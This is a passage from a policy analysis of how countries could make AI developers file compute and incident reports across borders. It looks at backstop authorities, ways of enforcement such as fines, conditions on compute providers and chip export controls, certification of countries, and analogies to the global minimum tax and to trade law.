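D could use such a list to estimate p instead of guessing it. Suppose a monitor lists 40 reportable incidents in a year that involve A's developers, and A holds reports on 24 of them. D would then estimate p at about 0.6. The true value is probably lower, because a developer is more likely to report an incident that has already appeared in the news.

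Governments rarely plan for independent detection of breaches. Of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 56 percent don't specify who would detect a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated company or name nobody in particular, and only about eight identify an outside monitor. These figures cover bans, but an authority enforcing a reporting duty has the same problem.

### Whether AI companies relocate to avoid rules

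A reporting rule could also lose coverage if companies moved to countries with lower values of p, which is a common prediction. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* suggests that developers facing burdensome rules might move to more permissive places. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects an AI equivalent of offshore finance. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments must trade off the risk of such moves against the risk of fragmented rules. Neither United Nations University nor Nussbaum names a developer that moved its headquarters or a training run to avoid a reporting duty.

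Two actual cases come closer, but neither involved reporting. Nussbaum notes that OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions, but OpenAI only withdrew a product from the market and didn't move its development. On ChinaTalk, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. If he is right, companies did use computing power abroad in response to a rule. But the American rule kept advanced chips out of China, and access to those chips is worth far more to a company than avoiding a reporting requirement.

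The cost of reporting is by itself a weak reason for a developer to move abroad. The proposed American compute rule would have required about 333 hours of work a year from each company, which would cost about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. By comparison, Heim put the computing cost of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations at more than $100 million. Developers are more likely to move to avoid what a report might lead to, such as delays, audits or the disclosure of secrets. The lack of known cases of such moves is weak evidence about the future, because so few compute-reporting duties have existed.

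Nussbaum compares AI to shipping, where many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia but operate from elsewhere. The comparison fits a developer that changes its legal address better than one that moves its data centres. If the ultimate parent company had to report the whole training run, a developer would gain much less from setting up a subsidiary at a new address.

### Ways to strengthen a weak authority

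Other countries can improve coverage by detecting more themselves or by helping A, and the best form of help depends on what A lacks. In the example where A is weak, raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 increases coverage from 0.58 to 0.70. Raising d to 0.9 instead increases it to 0.80, and doing both increases it to 0.86. Detection looks like the better choice for B, but a report that A obtains itself can reach every country A shares reports with, and it usually arrives sooner.

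If A lacks skilled staff, it can share specialists with other countries. A panel of 60 independent experts already supports the European AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict. The office also pays the evaluation organisation METR to help assess the risk of losing control of a model, as Schwab and colleagues report. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes how even the EU has had trouble hiring. Sharing makes sense because ten small countries would otherwise compete for the same few people. But A still needs an official who can order a developer to correct an error in a compute report, because a shared expert who finds the error doesn't have that power.

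A regional authority would combine staff and legal power in one place. Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, would prefer central oversight at EU level to a separate national system, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Experts have also called for a European digital agency (Euronews, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026). A regional authority could suit compute reports, which are few and technical. It suits urgent incidents less well, because someone nearby still has to act, for example to disconnect an AI agent at a hospital. A failure at the authority would also affect every member country. Countries outside the EU would first need a treaty to create one.

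Under delegated collection, A keeps the legal duty but appoints an authority in another country, B, to receive and check the reports. A could set this up faster than a regional body, and it would solve a staff shortage without new hiring. However, A may never build its own capacity, and B obtains sensitive information about A's companies. The arrangement should therefore guarantee A a copy of every report and expire after a few years unless A renews it. Schwab and colleagues describe a looser version, in which a country shares its incident database with the European AI Office and relies on that office's powers. They warn that in such arrangements the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and the methods.

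Money helps only if people with the right skills are available to hire. Donors may also expect influence in return for funding, and charging a fee for each report would avoid the need for them. If A employed three specialists at a total cost of €450,000 a year and received fifteen reports a year, a fee of €30,000 per report would cover that cost. The fee would be trivial compared with the cost of a large training run, but an authority with only two developers to charge would depend heavily on both. A minimum contribution from the state budget would reduce that dependence.

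A could phase in the duties to limit the work instead of adding staff. It could require only short notices of large training runs in the first year, then add full compute reports, and extend the duty to incidents in the third year. B's backstop would cover whatever A had not yet begun to collect. A should put the dates in its law from the start, because a government under pressure from companies could otherwise postpone the next phase indefinitely.

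### Who may judge another country's system

The power to declare a "systemic failure" may let strong states judge weak ones. Every country would formally have this power, but a small country might not dare to use it against a rich one whose market, aid or cloud services it depends on. A rich country could easily use it against a small one, and could apply standards of staffing and publication that only other rich countries can meet, then demand reports from the small country's companies.

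The objection is weaker for compute reports, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the primary authority for a large training run will often belong to a powerful state. The United States has no federal duty to report training runs and would fail the first of the four tests. In such cases, the danger is that weaker countries would be too cautious to declare a failure. The objection is much stronger for incident reports and for countries that host data centres.

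One reply is peer review, in which officials from several countries would apply the same four tests to A and publish the evidence. This would stop B from acting on a private grudge, but the reviewers might all come from the few countries that can spare technical staff, which would reproduce the problem. At least one reviewer should therefore come from a country with resources similar to A's. B should also have to pass the same review, so that it can't demand from A what it doesn't do itself. Even with these changes, review would be too slow for a training run that starts next month.

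A right to cure would give A time to fix a problem before B declares a failure. The EU uses this method with its own members. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission sent formal letters to governments that had missed deadlines for several laws unrelated to AI, and gave them two months to respond. One set of letters went to 18 countries, including France, Spain and Poland, so the procedure applies to powerful countries too. But those countries have accepted the Commission as a common enforcer, and A and B don't have one.

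Two months is also too short to fix some failures. Estonia's minister said the decisions needed for the country's AI oversight could come at the start of the next parliament's term, and she blamed part of the delay on the EU changing its AI laws in the meantime. The cure period should depend on which element is missing, because Country A can resume sending reports it already holds within weeks but may need a year or more to pass a law or recruit specialists.

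A long cure period would leave B without reports unless the backstop could apply in the meantime. B can avoid this by letting the backstop apply without a finding that A's government has failed. The objective conditions in B's clause already allow this when A has no reporting law or sharing agreement. If A has a law but lacks the staff to enforce it, the two countries could agree on a temporary backstop with an end date and a plan for technical help. B would then need to declare a systemic failure only if A refused such an agreement, or if A could collect and share reports but persistently chose not to.

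## Giving the backstop country a means of enforcement

A backstop authority that knows a report is missing still has to obtain it. Its chance of doing so, q in the coverage model, depends largely on what it can withhold from the developer. Country B has to use something within its reach that the developer owns or wants, such as a subsidiary, customers, rented computers or a supply of new chips, because it can't send officials into a headquarters in A or switch off chips in C.

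### Four means of pressure

| Means | Which countries hold it | How fast it works | Whom else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on a local affiliate | Any country where the developer has a subsidiary with assets | Months, or years if the developer appeals | Few people, unless the affiliate closes |
| Condition on market access | Countries whose customers the developer wants to keep | Quickly for a new model, slowly for one already in use | Local users of the model |
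| Duty on compute providers | Countries that host clusters or are home to the companies that own them | Within days, if the run hasn't finished | Cluster owners, who may lose business |
| Condition on chip exports | Mainly the United States | Slowly, because it affects future deliveries | Host countries and data centres that broke no rule |

Fines are the most familiar means of enforcement, but they work only if the affiliate has something to lose. Suppose the developer's affiliate in D is a small sales office with €2 million in the bank, and D fines it €10 million for a missing incident report. The developer could close the office and sell to D's customers online from A. Courts in A would probably not collect the unpaid part of the fine, since courts rarely enforce another country's fines.

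D could then block sales, but that would also take the agent away from every hospital that uses it, so the developer may doubt that D would do it. A threat to ban new models or new public contracts is more believable because nobody depends on those yet. D's public hospitals could also buy only from developers that promise in the contract to report incidents.

B has the most leverage over compute reports when it hosts the hardware. It could forbid the cluster owner to release the 30,000 chips for the split training run until the developer shows a filing receipt. The developer could continue with only the 20,000 chips in C, but the run would take 225 days instead of 90. The developer might also find replacement chips elsewhere, so the order works best when C has a similar rule. B has nothing left to withhold once the run is over and the developer has moved the model's weights.

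Few countries can use chip exports in this way. Transformer points out that American companies design and sell almost all AI chips, so the US government can block their export. This gives the United States the strongest means of enforcement, and it is also home to many of the developers that a backstop would need to reach.

### Certifying countries instead of checking filings

A group of countries could jointly restrict trade to put pressure on a government that fails to regulate its AI developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. It would develop minimum standards with national regulators, then assess whether each country had adopted them in law and could reliably enforce them. Participating countries would refuse imports of products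 whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to that country.

Civil aviation is the model for this kind of enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it doesn't punish governments that fall short. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight doesn't meet the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

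An optional clause in the proposal would make enforcement more automatic by requiring each country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments usually hope that another government will take on the burden of punishing an offender, but under this clause the restrictions would apply unless a government acted to avoid them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

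Certification is based on A's system as a whole, so it may not help B get a particular report. Suppose nine of A's ten developers file their reports and one doesn't. A fines that developer and keeps its certificate because its system works, but B still doesn't have the missing report. If A stops enforcing its rule altogether, it loses the certificate, and all ten developers, including the nine that filed, lose access to participating markets.

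Certification therefore addresses systemic failure, and countries would still need an ordinary backstop for individual filings. The main advantage of certification over a declaration by B is that B doesn't have to accuse A alone. The organisation could also monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, so that those countries could qualify.

Evidence from other fields is encouraging but indirect. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, reported that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Trager and colleagues caution that money laundering is hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much the better rules prevented. They also cite a study that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

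The sanction would be hardest to apply to the United States. If it failed certification, participating countries would have to refuse any product made with the help of American AI, which could include much of the software their own companies use. Few governments would do this over missing compute reports. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI had contributed to a product, and the proposal notes that software is harder to control than physical goods. The major powers agree less about AI than about aviation, so even choosing who governs the organisation would be contentious.

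### Reporting duties attached to chips

American export rules show how a government can attach a reporting duty to hardware and enforce it abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) let foreign data centres apply for approval to import advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to keep records for five years and tell the bureau if they failed to meet any requirement, in addition to the twice-yearly chip counts and inspections already mentioned. Those approved for a single country also had to list their current customers. An operator could lose its approval if it didn't comply or if its government ended its arrangement with the United States.

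Some of these duties came close to compute reporting. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, operators with worldwide approval also had to notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. But the US government never enforced the rule, so it provides no evidence about whether operators would have filed these reports or filed them accurately.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explain that the approval programme for data centres is also gone. *Controls In The Cloud* describes one possible remnant, an exception for certain preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates, but the rule's official summary doesn't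 mention it. The new rule is interim, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

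Companies must still file reports, mostly as a condition of an exemption. Chips for an American-owned company in those five countries need no licence, but the exporter must report the shipments monthly. Data centres may serve restricted customers without a licence if the computing power is only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The supplier must then report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. Katten warn that this exemption seems to contradict the rule's preamble, under which these operators will need a licence after 90 days.

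The rule's most useful feature for a backstop is how it treats missing information. An exporter has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping, so the government doesn't have to prove what the data centre is doing. B could similarly tell cluster owners to treat any large training run without a filing receipt as unreported.

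The information itself would be of little use to B. The licensing threshold corresponds to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the same peak speed and utilisation as in the split training run, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule covers far smaller projects than a compute-reporting rule would, but only if the customer has ties to a restricted country. Under the rule, no one would have to describe a large run by a French developer in Brazil. The reports also go to the American government, which has no duty under the rule to share them with B.

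Export conditions also work slowly, because withholding new chips doesn't switch off the ones already installed. A data centre that was serving restricted customers above the threshold before the rule took effect has 90 days to obtain a licence, and may face restrictions on future exports if it doesn't. The United States does claim some power over installed chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need American authorisation to start using them for restricted customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to an owner that took no part in the original sale.

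In the rule, the Commerce Department also threatens governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to buy chips. These measures resemble the trade sanctions in the certification proposal, but one government decides alone and applies its own standard.

Such conditions can hurt countries that have done nothing wrong. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most from the Diffusion Rule, because it was building data centres so quickly. Poland and the Baltic states faced limits on chip imports despite their support for American security policy. CSIS warned that countries treated this way might slowly move away from American technology, which would also weaken the United States' means of enforcement.

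Pressure on chip supplies can coincide with better reporting in the host country. The Vanguard USA reports that shortly before the November rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It doesn't say whether American pressure was the reason. The disclosures would give Malaysian officials their own evidence about large clusters.

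### The American exemption from the minimum tax

The global minimum tax shows that countries may agree to limit a backstop when it reaches companies from a powerful country. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that more than 140 countries had agreed on a "side-by-side" system. Milin and Georges explain in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the system lets groups headquartered in a qualifying country avoid two of the tax's rules. These are the income inclusion rule, which applies in the parent company's country, and the undertaxed profits rule, which is the last backstop.

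Only the United States qualifies so far, though others can apply in 2027 and 2028. Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. If an American group pays 5 percent on its profits in a country with a top-up tax, that country can collect the other 10 percentage points.

One view is that the agreement recognises an equivalent system. The United States introduced its own minimum tax on companies' foreign profits in 2017, before the global minimum tax existed. To qualify for the exemption, a country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and meaningful minimum taxes on domestic and foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that companies pay an effective rate below 15 percent. Further American tax cuts could therefore end the exemption. Governments will review the whole system by 2029.

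Milin and Georges, writing on the website of the FACT Coalition, an advocacy group, take the opposing view that a powerful state escaped the backstop. They argue that the criteria precisely match existing American policy. The American tax rate on foreign profits is 12.6 to 14 percent, below the global minimum of 15 percent. The American tax also combines profits from all foreign countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. In their example, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and none in the other. Even at the same 15 percent rate, the American method would add $10 in tax, while the global method would add $15.

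Before the agreement, the Trump administration and members of Congress had also threatened to retaliate with taxes and trade measures. The view of the exemption as an escape is more persuasive about how it arose, since governments designed the test to fit one country's existing law. But this view overstates the loss, because each country can still tax profits earned on its own territory. Milin and Georges themselves prefer the compromise to abandoning the minimum tax.

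An AI backstop could easily face the same problem, because the United States has many leading developers and no federal duty to report training runs. Suppose Congress required each developer to report only its total training compute for the year, and the US government asked B to accept this as equivalent. If B agreed, it would no longer know whether a developer that reported 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations had trained one model of that size or thirty models with 10<sup>25</sup> each.

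B should therefore publish its test for equivalence before any such negotiation and list the facts a report must contain. If B must still compromise, the tax agreement suggests that it should protect the duties most closely tied to B, such as those on cluster owners there. Similarly, D should insist on reports of incidents that damage systems in D. Any exemption should expire unless the countries renew it, because a review alone can leave a bad agreement in place.

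### What a demand for a report alone would solve

A backstop requires less of a developer than a tax or a ban, since the developer only has to send a document. This answers some of the legal objections to applying the rule across borders, but the backstop country also has to justify the penalty for refusing.

The first objection is that B has no right to regulate conduct in A or C. Countries can generally make rules for activities on their territory and for their own nationals. Many also claim power over conduct abroad that has effects at home, but other countries often dispute such claims. An order to a cluster owner in B is a clear use of territorial power. A demand for the whole run's total compute reaches further because it covers chips in C, but B can present it as a condition for using chips in B. Trager and colleagues expect controversy if one country insists on monitoring another's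 companies directly. Requiring a report is less intrusive, as long as B doesn't use the requirement to claim a general right to inspect the developer.

Secrecy laws are harder to deal with. A might forbid its developers to send technical information abroad, so that a developer could obey B only by breaking A's law. The Diffusion Rule made some allowance for this by letting applicants leave out their list of customers if a law prohibited sharing it. The November rule is stricter, since it treats a data centre that is unable to provide information much like one that refuses to.

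A short report reduces the conflict, because the total compute, sites, dates and parent company's name reveal nothing about the developer's code or data. Officials who also know how well the finished model performs can estimate the efficiency of the developer's methods but can't tell what the methods are. B could accept these basic facts from the developer and request anything more sensitive from A's authority. If A prohibited the developer from reporting even the basic facts, B shouldn't fine it for obeying A. B could still deny the developer access to chips in B, because otherwise A could defeat the backstop by passing a secrecy law.

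Trade law limits the penalty more than the report. Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI products could fit within World Trade Organization rules, which allow measures to protect life, health and essential security. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether these rules cover AI at all. A restriction may also have to pass a "necessity test", which weighs four things:

- the importance of the public interest at stake
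- how much the measure contributes to it
- how much the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

The last of these favours asking for a report before imposing a ban. If D banned every model from A because A had no reporting rule, A could reply that D should have asked for the reports first. D would be in a stronger position if it had asked and the developer had refused. D would also need to treat its own developers the same way, because the rules prohibit arbitrary discrimination. Trager and colleagues think that restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably pass the test, but AI has no agreed reporting standard yet.

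Asking only for a report reduces the political risk of retaliation but does not remove it. A report takes no tax revenue from A and costs the developer little, so A has less reason to start a trade dispute over it. However, A may care more about information on its most advanced models than about money. A small country that depends on American chips would also have to consider the measures the Commerce Department can already use against it. Backstop countries could reduce the risk by acting together, since A would find it harder to punish many countries than one.

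B can also limit the dispute by starting with the mildest penalty that might work. In the split training run, the backstop deadline was 17 May and training was due to start on 2 June. B could warn the developer and the cluster owner on 18 May, then begin a daily fine on 25 May. If the report still hadn't arrived by 2 June, the owner would have to withhold the 30,000 chips from the developer until the report arrived. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, each day of delay would cost $1.44 million.

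Who bears that cost depends on the contract. For the American rule, Katten advise data centres to include rights to audit customers, suspend their service and terminate their contracts. B could require similar terms, including one that makes a customer pay for reserved chips during a suspension. The developer would then pay for refusing to file, so the owner would lose nothing by obeying the order.
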